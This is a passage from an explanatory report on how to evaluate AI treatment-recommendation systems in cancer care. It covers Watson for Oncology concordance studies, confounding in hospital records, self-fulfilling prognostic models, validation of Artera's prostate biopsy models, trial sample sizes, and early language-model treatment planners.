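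Most of the evidence is from small studies of past cases at single hospitals. The median study had 175 patients, and 22 of the 59 studies had 100 or fewer. Wu and colleagues rated 24 studies as high quality, 30 as moderate and 5 as low. They also suspect that studies with low concordance, especially those of commercial products such as Watson, are less likely to be published. If so, the typical published concordance figure is too high.

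### Why Watson and the doctors disagreed

Many disagreements were about access to drugs. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 40.5% of the disagreements over metastatic breast cancer arose because Watson recommended drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors, which China had not yet approved. Lee and colleagues found that Watson's concordance in metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after South Korea's national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs. Korean doctors started to use those drugs, while Watson continued to recommend older regimens.

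Local habits also led to disagreement. Choi and colleagues listed the reasons for all 38 cases in which the board's choice was not among Watson's "recommended" options. In 30 of them, the hospital routinely used a different drug regimen from the one Watson recommended. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that their insurance did not cover. The last two cases depended on medical history. One patient had already responded well to a combination called FOLFOX, which the board wanted to use again, but Watson recommended different drugs.

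A single regimen can change a study's concordance rate. In Qingdao, 55 patients received the SOX combination, which Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues calculated that concordance would have been 77.9% instead of 54.5% if Watson had listed it. They cite earlier research that found SOX similarly safe and effective, so these 55 disagreements are weak evidence that either side was wrong.

Age and frailty are more worrying reasons for disagreement, because the proposed treatment might harm the patient. Several studies found less agreement for older patients, whom doctors often treated more gently than Watson proposed. Wu and colleagues regard this as appropriate clinical judgment. It often is, but some older patients who are fit enough for standard treatment do not get it. A concordance study cannot show whether a disagreement was due to sound caution or undertreatment.

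The reasons clinicians give for disagreeing with Watson suggest faults on both sides. Xu and colleagues recorded these reasons in a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer cases. In 48% of the disagreements, the doctors' judgment differed from Watson's advice, and in 33% they considered the advice inconsistent with the NCCN guideline. The treatment was unavailable in China in 11% and missing from Watson in 8%. The doctors were justifying their own decisions, so an independent panel might have classified the cases differently.

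Guidelines also have gaps. In one study of the Dutch program Oncoguide, the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the discordant cases. It is useful for a board to know that the guideline doesn't cover a case, but this kind of disagreement does not count against the board's decision.

### How often do experts disagree with each other?

An 85% concordance with a tumor board would be poor if any two competent boards agreed in 99% of cases, but as good as anyone could expect if they agreed in only 85%. In the second case, a concordance of 95% might mean that the program had copied one board's peculiarities. Giving the same cases to two boards would directly measure how often they agree. The studies by Kim, Choi, Tian and their colleagues each used only one board, so their evidence is indirect.

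Guidelines can allow more than one treatment for the same patient, so two tumor boards could choose differently without either making a mistake. In the Korean colorectal study, 97.1% of the board's decisions and 88.4% of Watson's "recommended" options complied with the NCCN guideline, yet the two matched in only 46.4% of cases. So in at least 27 of the 69 cases, both followed the guideline and still chose differently.

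Boards also disagree with their own past decisions. At Manipal Hospitals, concordance rose after the board reviewed its old cases. Tian and colleagues cite a similar rise in concordance for breast cancer, from 77% to 93%, after a second review of the cases in which Watson and the doctors had disagreed. Doctors do change their minds as evidence changes, but this method exaggerates the improvement, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise concordance but not lower it. A fair review would also reopen some of the cases that already matched.

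Suwanvecho and colleagues tested the doctors' decisions as well as the software. They assembled 313 pairs of treatments for breast, colon, lung and rectal cancer at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Each pair contained one of Watson's "recommended" options and the treatment the hospital's doctors gave. In 166 pairs the treatments were identical, and nobody reviewed them further. For the other 147, staff concealed which option came from Watson, put the pairs in random order and gave them to a panel of experienced oncologists, who reached a joint verdict.

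The panel judged one or both treatments unacceptable in 94 pairs, or 30% of the 313. Only Watson's option was unacceptable in 47 pairs, only the hospital's in 19, and both in 28. In another 32 pairs the panel accepted both treatments but preferred Watson's in 18 and the hospital's in 14. It considered the two treatments equally good in another 21 pairs.

The 30% is a share of all the pairs, including the 166 with identical treatments, which the panel never saw. Among the pairs the panel rated, the figure is 64%. If all the identical treatments were acceptable, the hospital's doctors made an acceptable choice in 85% of pairs and Watson in 76%. The published figure of 70% for Watson is lower because it leaves out the 19 pairs in which only Watson's option was acceptable. But the panel might well have rejected some of the identical treatments, since it found both options unacceptable in 28 of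 the pairs it rated.

Other choices also affect the result. The researchers included only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed one of the most common reasons for disagreement. They also left out pairs from cases where Watson gave several "recommended" options and none matched the doctors' treatment, because repeated comparisons could have revealed which option was Watson's. The 313 pairs came from at most 276 patients, so some patients counted more than once.

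The blinding was a strength, because reviewers may judge a treatment differently if they know that a computer suggested it. But the panel was still not neutral, because its members worked at Bumrungrad and defined "acceptable" as compliant with the hospital's practices. They could therefore reject a good treatment only because Bumrungrad did not use it, which was more likely to count against Watson than against their colleagues. IBM paid for the study and employed several of the researchers, who had an interest in a result that favored Watson.

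By the hospital's own standard, the panel rejected the treatment the hospital's doctors had given in 47 of 313 pairs, or 15%. Some of these treatments were probably out of date, since the doctors chose them in 2017 and 2018 and the panel judged them in 2019. A program that copied the doctors perfectly would have scored 100% for concordance and repeated all 47 rejected treatments.

### What does a disagreement tell a clinician?

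Suppose a decision has two options and only one is right. A system picks the right one 90% of the time and a clinician 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and the clinician alone in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%. They therefore disagree in 22% of cases, and the system is right in 13.5 / 22, or 61%, of those.

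The table gives the result for 1,000 cases. The last column shows how it changes if both accuracies stay the same but the system and the clinician often make the same mistakes.

| | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Only the system right | 135 | 70 |
| Only the clinician right | 85 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Concordance | 78% | 91% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 98% | 91% |
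| Chance that the system is right when they disagree | 61% | 78% |

If errors are independent, a clinician who always followed this system would be right in 135 of the 220 discordant cases instead of 85. But 85 of the changes would replace a right decision with a wrong one. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review the case, but not to switch automatically.

The clinician also needs to know who is more accurate. If the system were right 85% of the time and the clinician 90%, they would still agree in 78% of cases, but the system would be right in only 39% of their disagreements. A hospital that knew only the concordance could not tell this case from one in which the system was more accurate.

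Overall accuracy may not help much either, because disagreements tend to occur in hard cases. Suppose the system is right in 60% of those cases and the clinician in 75%. By the same calculation, the system has a 33% chance of being right when they differ, even if it is more accurate than the clinician across all patients.

Real decisions often have more than two options, so the system and the clinician can both be wrong and still disagree. In the example with independent errors, this would add up to 15 disagreements. If it added all 15, the system would be right in 57% of discordant cases, the clinician in 36% and neither in 6%. The Bangkok panel rejected both treatments much more often than 6% of the time. In the 66 pairs where it accepted exactly one, it accepted the hospital's treatment in 47 (71%), but it relied on local practice, which favored the hospital.

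### When agreement is less reassuring

A shared mistake counts as a match, so in the table, shared errors raise concordance from 78% to 91% but lower the chance that agreed advice is right from 98% to 91%. A hospital that looked only at concordance would think the system had improved, although its accuracy had not changed.

Systems and doctors can make the same mistake for many reasons. If a laboratory reports the wrong HER2 result, both will probably choose the wrong drug. They may also follow the same outdated guideline or rely on a trial whose participants were fitter than the patient. Watson and the boards in Shanghai and at Gachon all used the NCCN guidelines.

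The Bangkok study shows little about how common shared errors are. The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 of the 147 pairs it rated and the hospital's in 47. If these rejections were independent, it would have rejected both options in about 24 pairs, and it rejected both in 28. Using all 313 pairs as the denominator lowers the expected number to 11 and makes the overlap look much larger than chance, but this assumes that every identical treatment was acceptable. The panel never reviewed the identical treatments, which would include any errors that Watson and the doctors shared exactly.

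Agreement also becomes less informative if the doctors see the system's advice before they decide. Choi and colleagues write that their board had already made its recommendations, but also that it referred to Watson's options when reaching its final decision. If the board used Watson's list, that may explain some of the 87.7% agreement.

McNamara and colleagues measured such an influence in a breast cancer study. According to a review by Wu and colleagues, blood cancer specialists agreed with Watson in 60.7% of cases without its help and 88.5% with it, while breast cancer specialists agreed in 80.8% of cases either way. The reviewers see this as a benefit for doctors who lack expertise in breast cancer. They may be right, since the breast cancer specialists already agreed with Watson fairly often, but agreement would also have risen if the other doctors had accepted bad advice from Watson.

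### Did patients live longer when Watson agreed?

Some researchers looked at survival as well as agreement. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Tian and colleagues concluded that agreement with Watson still predicted survival after they had adjusted for other factors.

All the patients received the treatment their board had chosen, so the study compared patients whose board had picked something on Watson's list (the concordant group) with patients whose board had not (the discordant group). These groups differed from the start. In the concordant group, 21% had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the discordant group. Cancer had spread to many lymph nodes (the N3 category) in 37.5% of the concordant group and 52.3% of the discordant group. Patients with less advanced cancer tend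 to live longer regardless of what Watson recommends.

This is an example of confounding by indication, the distortion that arises because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are. The researchers tried to correct for it with a statistical model that adjusted for stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the cancer cells looked. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.312, meaning patients in the concordant group died at about 31% of the rate in the other group. After adjustment, it was 0.374. The abstract mistakenly presents the unadjusted figure as the adjusted one.

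The adjusted difference is still large, but the model did not adjust for general fitness, other illnesses, the number of affected lymph nodes or whether a patient could afford the drugs. Of the 107 discordant patients, 55 had received SOX, which the researchers considered an effective treatment. If SOX worked about as well as Watson's options, the choice of drugs can hardly explain why the concordant group lived almost twice as long. Adding SOX to Watson's list would have moved those 55 patients into the concordant group and changed the survival comparison without changing anyone's treatment.

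The Shanghai researchers also found that patients in concordant cases survived longer. They did not adjust for differences between the groups, and suggested that older age and more complex disease were probably a major reason for the worse survival of patients in discordant cases.

### Concordance as a first safety check

In 2017, Andrew Norden told his colleagues at IBM that the company's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", according to slides obtained by STAT. He expected sophisticated customers to demand forward-looking studies of guideline compliance, costs and quality of care, and he thought the product was unlikely to improve any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" while IBM was already selling the software.

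STAT did not report which features of the studies Norden had in mind. Loose matching and the exclusion of unsupported cases would both have had the effect he described. Generous interpretation also contributed. Tian and colleagues described the recommendations as "mostly concordant" although 45.5% of them did not match. Norden's criticism of IBM's studies does not directly apply to their study, which was a hospital's own, but like many of the others, it counted "for consideration" as a match.

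High concordance also has limited value for an expert board, because a program that always agrees with it can save time but cannot improve a decision. Vincent The worked for MRDM, a Dutch company helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands. He told STAT that his company had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would "challenge us in our thinking".

Concordance is still worth measuring before anyone acts on a system's advice. Measuring it is quick and cheap, and it puts no patient at risk if the doctors decide without seeing the output. Watson's 5 matches in 42 gastric cancer cases showed that it did not fit practice at that hospital. The fall to 20.3% in South Korea showed that its advice had not kept up with the treatments doctors were using. Suwanvecho and colleagues call blinded comparisons a reasonable "first step", and Oehring and colleagues argue that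 hospitals should use only systems with high concordance.

Requiring near-perfect agreement with a tumor board could exclude a system that was better than the board, since such a system would have to disagree with it sometimes. The risk is small in routine cases with strong evidence for one treatment, where a disagreement most likely means the software is wrong or lacks information. Hospitals could reasonably require near-perfect agreement in those cases and have independent experts review disagreements in harder ones.

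This kind of screen can miss rare dangers. If researchers checked 175 patients, the median number in the review by Wu and colleagues, and found no dangerous recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 2,000 cancer patients a year, that would mean up to 34 dangerous recommendations a year. The researchers would also have to examine everything the system recommended, because its list can include the board's choice and still contain a dangerous treatment. Experts from other hospitals should also review a sample of the matching cases, because the system and the board could have made the same mistake.

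## What evidence shows that a recommended treatment is better for the patient?

Concordance cannot show whether a system's advice helps patients, so researchers also have to look at patients' outcomes. They can easily misread these outcomes. A model can accurately predict which patients will relapse and still lead to bad treatment advice, because its predictions describe patients under the treatments their doctors gave them.

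### The treatment effect

For patients with the same characteristics:

treatment effect = expected outcome with treatment − expected outcome without treatment

Chemotherapy lowers the invented breast cancer patient's risk of recurrence from 30% to 26%, an effect of −4 percentage points.

To show whether chemotherapy helps, the recurrence rates with and without it must refer to the same kind of patient. The rates in hospital records don't, because doctors decided which women had chemotherapy.

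### How hospital records can reverse the sign

Suppose 1,000 women have records identical to hers. Half of them have a worrying feature that their doctors noticed but nobody entered in the database. Without chemotherapy, 40% of these higher-risk women would have a recurrence, compared with 20% of the others, so the average is 30%. Chemotherapy lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in both groups. The doctors give it to 80% of the higher-risk women and 20% of the lower-risk women.

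| | Had chemotherapy | Recurrences | No chemotherapy | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 400 | 144 (36%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Lower risk | 100 | 16 (16%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All women | 500 | 160 (32%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

A model trained on these records would have only the figures in the bottom row. It would predict a 32% risk of recurrence with chemotherapy and 24% without, as if the treatment caused 8 recurrences per 100 women when it prevents 4. This error is called confounding by indication. Both predictions would pass a test of accuracy because they match the recurrence rates in the treated and untreated groups. Ten times as many records would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

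If the database included the worrying feature, researchers could compare women within each risk group and find the 4-point benefit. But they can't tell from the database whether it includes every reason the doctors had for choosing a treatment. Random assignment avoids this problem. With 250 women from each risk group in each arm, the recurrence rates would be 26% and 30%.

A faithful explanation of the confounded model would list chemotherapy among the things that raise the patient's risk, and an oncologist would probably notice the problem. Milder confounding is harder to spot. If the doctors had treated 57.5% of the higher-risk women and 42.5% of the others, the records would show a benefit of 1 point. Nothing in the explanation would look odd, but many women who would accept the treatment for a benefit of 4 points would decline it for 1.

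In the Qingdao study of Watson for Oncology, patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice, but this result may be confounded in both directions. The survival gap was statistically significant in stages II and III but not in stage IV. Eleven of the stage IV patients whose treatment differed from Watson's advice had surgery after drug treatment. Tian and colleagues explain that their hospital operated on some patients whose tumors had shrunk or disappeared. Some of the patients whose doctors departed from Watson's advice were therefore already doing well, which may have narrowed the gap in stage IV. The researchers still took their survival results as support for the software's safety and effectiveness.

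*AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 15 studies of systems that guide the choice or intensity of chemotherapy. Most of the studies were retrospective, and many compared patients whose treatment happened to match the model's recommendation with patients whose treatment did not.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Doctors who act on a model's forecasts change the outcomes it was built to predict. The model can then look accurate because its use has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical cancer center.

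The center gives patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy, which is meant to relieve symptoms or slow the disease rather than cure it. Experts advise the center to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the center has stopped treating the patients radiotherapy was helping and still treats those who do not benefit.

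Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, is 0.60 when everyone is treated. After the center adopts the new policy, the AUC rises to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

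The model's explanation would not reveal the mistake, because fast tumor growth is the true reason for the poor forecast and any oncologist would find it plausible. It explains why the patient is likely to die soon, but the doctor needs to know whether radiotherapy would help.

Checking calibration would give a warning in this example, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But a useful model should lose some calibration once doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where the treatment made no difference.

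A model's accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose it identifies patients at high risk of recurrence, and doctors start giving them an effective drug that nobody received before. Fewer of them relapse than the model predicted, and their relapse rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients, so the AUC can fall. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was helping its patients.

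The proofs cover a simple situation, with one treatment, one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations of this situation, the AUC of harmful models could rise even when treatment effects were not extreme, sometimes by more than 0.1. The researchers give small cell lung cancer as a real example, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. They don't claim that those scores have done harm, but a good AUC would not rule out harm.

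### A model tested on a randomized trial

Researchers can use old randomized trials to test treatment advice without waiting years for new outcomes. These trials assigned patients to treatment at random, the outcomes are already known, and researchers can run a new model on the stored samples. The US company Artera has done this with a test for men with prostate cancer that has not spread.

Many of these men have radiotherapy, and some also have hormone therapy, which suppresses testosterone or blocks its action. Hormone therapy lowers the risk that the cancer will spread, but it can cause hot flashes, sexual problems, muscle loss and osteoporosis. Most men treated with radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases, so a test that identified who benefits from hormone therapy would spare many men these side effects.

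In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) built the model from the archives of US and Canadian trials. They first trained a neural network to recognize patterns in more than 2.5 million small image patches from biopsy slides, without any information about outcomes. They then combined these patterns with clinical data and outcomes from 2,024 men to produce a score for how much each man would benefit from short-term hormone therapy. The researchers set a cutoff that classed about a third of the men as positive, or likely to benefit, and then made no further changes to the model.

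The second step had a weakness because all 974 men who had hormone therapy came from one trial and all 1,050 who did not came from another. Nobody had randomly assigned the men to the two groups, so a difference between the trials could have appeared in the model as an effect of treatment.

The validation did not have this weakness because it used a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. Slides were available for 1,594 of these men, whose median follow-up was 14.9 years. The table shows the estimated share of men whose cancer had spread to distant sites within 15 years.

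| Model result | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 points |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 points |

The hazard ratio for metastasis was 0.34 in positive men and 0.92 in negative men. A difference like this between groups is a treatment-by-marker interaction, and it needs its own statistical test because a benefit can be significant in one group and not in the other by chance, even when the true effect is the same in both. The interaction test gave P = 0.01, so a difference this large would be unlikely if hormone therapy worked equally well in both groups.

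Because treatment was assigned at random, the same figures can also be used to estimate the results of following the test. If doctors gave hormone therapy only to men who tested positive, about 6.2% of all the men would have metastases within 15 years, compared with 5.9% if everyone had it and 9.8% if nobody did. For every 1,000 men, following the test would mean about 3 more men with metastases than treating everyone, but about 660 would avoid the drugs, and many men would accept that exchange.

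The estimate of 3 extra metastases is uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit in negative men runs from −2.8 to 3.7 points. At the upper end, withholding the drugs from negative men would lead to about 24 extra metastases per 1,000 men. The trial did not find a benefit in these men, but it did not rule out one that some of them would want.

The researchers found no clear interaction for overall survival (P = 0.23) or for survival without metastasis (P = 0.31). They argue that these outcomes are poor tests of the model because 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer. That explanation is reasonable, and deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern as metastases. But the trial still provides no evidence that men live longer if doctors use the test to choose their treatment.

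It is also unclear how independent the validation was. The paper calls the two statisticians who carried it out independent, but their listed affiliation was Artera. A conference abstract published by UROONCO (2022) had already announced a successful validation on the same trial with somewhat different figures, including 61% of men with a negative result, compared with 66% in the paper. If the developers changed the model between the abstract and the paper, they did so already knowing something about how it performed on this trial.

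### Later validation

Artera's second model is for men with high-risk disease, for whom the usual question is how long to continue hormone therapy. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, trained it on six randomized trials and tested it on a seventh, which had assigned 1,192 men to 4 or 28 months of treatment. The longer course lowered the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points in men with a positive result and by 0 points in the rest (P = 0.04 for the interaction). The researchers conclude that about a third of high-risk men could safely skip the extra 24 months. "Safely" is too strong, because the hazard ratio in the negative group was 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.84, which is compatible with the longer course substantially benefiting those men or harming them.

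A third analysis looked at abiraterone, a drug that doctors add to long-term hormone therapy. OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates* describes results published in June 2026 for 1,137 men from two randomized trials. In the quarter of men with the highest risk scores, abiraterone raised five-year survival without metastasis from 62% to 81%. In the others, it raised survival from 82% to 84% (P = 0.02 for the interaction). The model was originally prognostic, so in this case men at higher risk did benefit more. But there was no such interaction for time to distant metastasis, the outcome that showed one in the first two studies. All three analyses support the idea that biopsy slides contain information about treatment benefit, but the outcomes that reveal it differ between them.

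A 2026 validation in the British CHHiP trial, covered in UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026), tested Artera's prognostic model, not its model for predicting benefit from hormone therapy. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* estimates that using the hormone therapy model would save $12,296 per patient compared with giving hormone therapy according to NCCN risk groups, and would add 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, or about four days in full health. These estimates reuse the RTOG 9408 data, so they are not independent evidence that the model works.

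Retrospective tests have other limits even when the treatment was randomized. Researchers can choose cutoffs and outcomes after the results are available, some slides are missing, and care has changed since the patients enrolled. For example, modern radiotherapy uses higher doses, so hormone therapy may add less benefit. For reasons like these, *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* describes such models as promising but not yet fully ready for use.

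Daniel Spratt, first author of the hormone therapy paper, said there were "zero prospectively validated biomarkers" for predicting which men with localized disease benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *ASTRO*. He was presenting BALANCE, an example of prospective validation. The trial enrolled men whose cancer had returned after surgery, classified their tumors with a gene-expression test and randomly assigned them to radiotherapy with or without the hormone drug apalutamide. ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* reports that only men with the luminal B subtype benefited from adding the drug. The trial was fairly early (phase II), and its test measures gene activity instead of analyzing images, but developers of image-based tests could use the same design.

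In lung cancer, a test that measures the protein TROP2 on digitized slides is at a similar stage to Artera's. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, in a randomized trial, patients with a positive result did better on the drug datopotamab deruxtecan than on standard chemotherapy. The oncologist Mihaela Aldea considers the marker truly predictive but noted nobody had yet published a prospective validation.

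### What the FDA authorized

In July 2025, the US FDA (2025) authorized ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The authorization does not cover predictions of who benefits from hormone therapy.

The authorized device is also a different model. It uses only the slide images. According to the FDA's decision summary, any clinical data a laboratory enters appear in the report but do not affect the result. In a study of 886 patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category. Within the low-risk category, the risk was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men, though the study included only 72 African American patients.

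Artera sells the hormone therapy prediction as part of a separate laboratory test. A sample report shows the result as "positive" or "negative", next to the risk estimates. When the FDA authorized ArteraAI Prostate, it reviewed only an outcome model. The claim about treatment benefit rests on the published trial analyses, but a doctor who sees both results in the report and has heard about the authorization could easily assume that the FDA had reviewed both.

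### From stored records to live use

Developers usually start with a retrospective test on existing patient records. If the records come from a randomized trial, as with RTOG 9408, the test can measure a treatment effect, but with ordinary hospital records, confounding could explain any result.

A hospital can then run the system silently, so that the software processes each new patient's record but clinicians don't see its advice. This shows how often real records lack the information the system needs, whether its advice reflects current treatments, and how often that advice differs from the clinicians' decisions. It also allows a fair test of the system's forecasts, because a forecast that nobody has seen cannot change anyone's treatment. A silent run cannot show whether the advice helps patients, since nobody follows it. The hospital needs to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden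 output points to a dangerous mistake in a patient's care.

In prospective use, clinicians see the advice and researchers record what they do with it. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 patients in ASTuTE, an Australian study of Artera's test in men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer. Before the test, each man and his doctor decided whether he would have hormone therapy, and they decided again after seeing the result. The decision changed in 55 cases (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had planned to have hormone therapy, 52 decided against it, while only 3 of the other 126 decided to have it.

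These figures show that the test influences decisions, but not whether the new decisions were better, because the study has no outcome data yet. It also has no control group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second discussion even without a test result. Artera collaborated on the study, and two of the authors work for the company. The researchers acknowledge these limits and plan to enroll 800 men and follow them for longer.

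Only 15% of these men had a positive result, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408, so it is uncertain whether a positive result still identifies the same kind of patient. Their risk of metastasis was also low. The median ten-year risk was 2.6% for men in the less favorable risk group, who made up three-quarters of the total. Even if hormone therapy reduced that risk by two-thirds, as it did for men with a positive result in RTOG 9408, the benefit would be about 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the men with a positive result declined hormone therapy, and most of those who declined had a low absolute risk.

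Long-term follow-up without a control group will not fully answer the question either. Artera's registry, DIRECT-AI, will track treatment decisions first and then metastases and deaths, according to the blog post *ArteraAI Prostate* (2026). If the patients do better than earlier ones, the reason could be better scans or newer drugs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make this point about before-and-after comparisons in general. They recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign doctors or other caregivers to have access to the model or not, then compare the average outcomes of their patients.

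The review of 15 studies shows that most published work on AI-guided chemotherapy has not reached that stage. China's National Cancer Center has started SINGULARITY, a study of a system that combines genetic, imaging and clinical data with patients' preferences to recommend standard treatments. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in personalized standard regimen recommendation* describes a plan to collect real-world data to the standards of a clinical trial. Careful data collection will help, but it will not remove confounding unless the study also randomly assigns who gets the system's advice or the treatment.

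Researchers have run randomized trials of other kinds of AI in cancer care. In one at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, software searched patients' records for signs that their cancer had progressed and, when it found them, triggered emails about clinical trials. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* reports that the researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the patients to the email group and the rest to a group without emails. The software did not recommend treatments, but the study shows that a hospital can build random assignment into its ordinary record system.

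### How many patients would a trial need?

Suppose 80% of patients survive five years with usual care, and a system's advice would raise this to 83%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of patients in each arm is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

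Here p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. For survival rates of 0.83 and 0.80, the formula gives about 2,600 patients per arm.

That number assumes the advice changes every patient's treatment. If doctors would have chosen the same treatment without the system for 90% of patients, only the other 10% can benefit from it. A 3-point gain among those 10% is a 0.3-point gain overall, so the trial has to distinguish 80.3% from 80%. The difference is one-tenth as large, and because the formula squares it, the trial needs about a hundred times as many patients, or 277,000 per arm.

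Researchers can avoid most of this dilution by randomizing only the discordant cases. The doctors record the treatment they would choose before the system gives its advice. If the two agree, the patient gets that treatment and does not enter the comparison. If they differ, the patient is randomly assigned to one of the two treatments. The expected difference is again 3 points, so the trial needs 2,600 patients per arm. Finding those 5,200 discordant cases means screening about 52,000 patients.

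The next table adds the same calculation for a system that changes 27.5% of decisions, the rate in ASTuTE.

| Whom the trial randomizes | Decisions the advice changes | Patients per arm | Patients to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| All patients | 27.5% | 36,000 | 73,000 |
| All patients | 10% | 277,000 | 555,000 |
| Discordant cases only | 27.5% | 2,600 | 19,000 |
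| Discordant cases only | 10% | 2,600 | 52,000 |

For comparison, the OPTIMA breast cancer trial enrolled 4,429 patients. Screening 52,000 patients would be easier than enrolling that many, because software could do much of the screening from existing records, but it would still take many hospitals several years.

Cluster trials need even more patients, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less independent information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ICC measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 patients per doctor and an ICC of 0.01, the trial would need about 1.5 times as many patients, or more than 400,000 per arm instead of 277,000. A cluster trial of a system that rarely changes decisions is therefore unrealistic if the outcome is survival.

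A 3-point gain among discordant patients may be optimistic. In the earlier example with independent errors, following the system in every disagreement would produce a net gain for only 50 of 220 patients, or 23%. For the average gain to reach 3 points, the right treatment would have to raise a patient's chance of surviving five years by about 13 points over the wrong one, and few choices between two acceptable cancer treatments make that much difference.

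Randomizing discordant cases also has an ethical limit. Doctors can leave the choice to chance only if they consider both treatments acceptable, so they would have to exclude cases in which the system's advice looked dangerous. The trial could then show that following the system helped on average, even if the system sometimes gave advice that no doctor should follow. To test the system fairly, researchers would have to count and report the excluded cases.

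Trials can be smaller if they measure outcomes that occur sooner or more often than death. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the comparison group reflect real clinical practice and that outcomes be clinically meaningful and directly relevant to patients. Serious side effects and quality of life qualify, and they matter especially when a system mainly advises less treatment, as Artera's test did in Australia. A trial could show within a year or two that men who skip hormone therapy feel better.

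Showing that skipping the drugs is safe would take much longer. If the ten-year risk of metastasis is 2.6%, a trial would need to follow about 4,000 men per arm for ten years to rule out an increase of 1 percentage point.

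## How well do current language models recommend cancer treatment?

Companies often replace a language model within months, before a long trial could finish, so researchers use quicker tests. They compare a model's advice with guidelines or doctors' decisions, or ask oncologists to rate the advice.

### From a case summary to a plan

Current systems usually start with a written summary of the patient's age, stage, test results, other illnesses and earlier treatments. A doctor may write it, or software may assemble it from hospital records. Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*, describe a program from their own company that fills in a tumor board's form for lung cancer. In ten synthetic cases, the best of six language models filled in 80% of the fields correctly. Mistakes at this step matter because a biomarker or earlier treatment left out of the summary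 can change which advice is right.

The language model then writes its recommendation a word or part of a word at a time, based on the case summary and the text so far. If it can't look anything up, it relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date. *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCCN made 241 updates to its 88 guidelines in 2024. The paper's system, GatorOnco, can pause while writing, search the NCCN guidelines, and continue with the passages it finds.

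For the invented breast cancer patient, such a system might search for guidance on chemotherapy. Her record has no recurrence score, so a good answer would recommend ordering the gene test. The system could fail by searching the wrong part of the guideline, misreading the passage, or recommending chemotherapy without accounting for the missing score.

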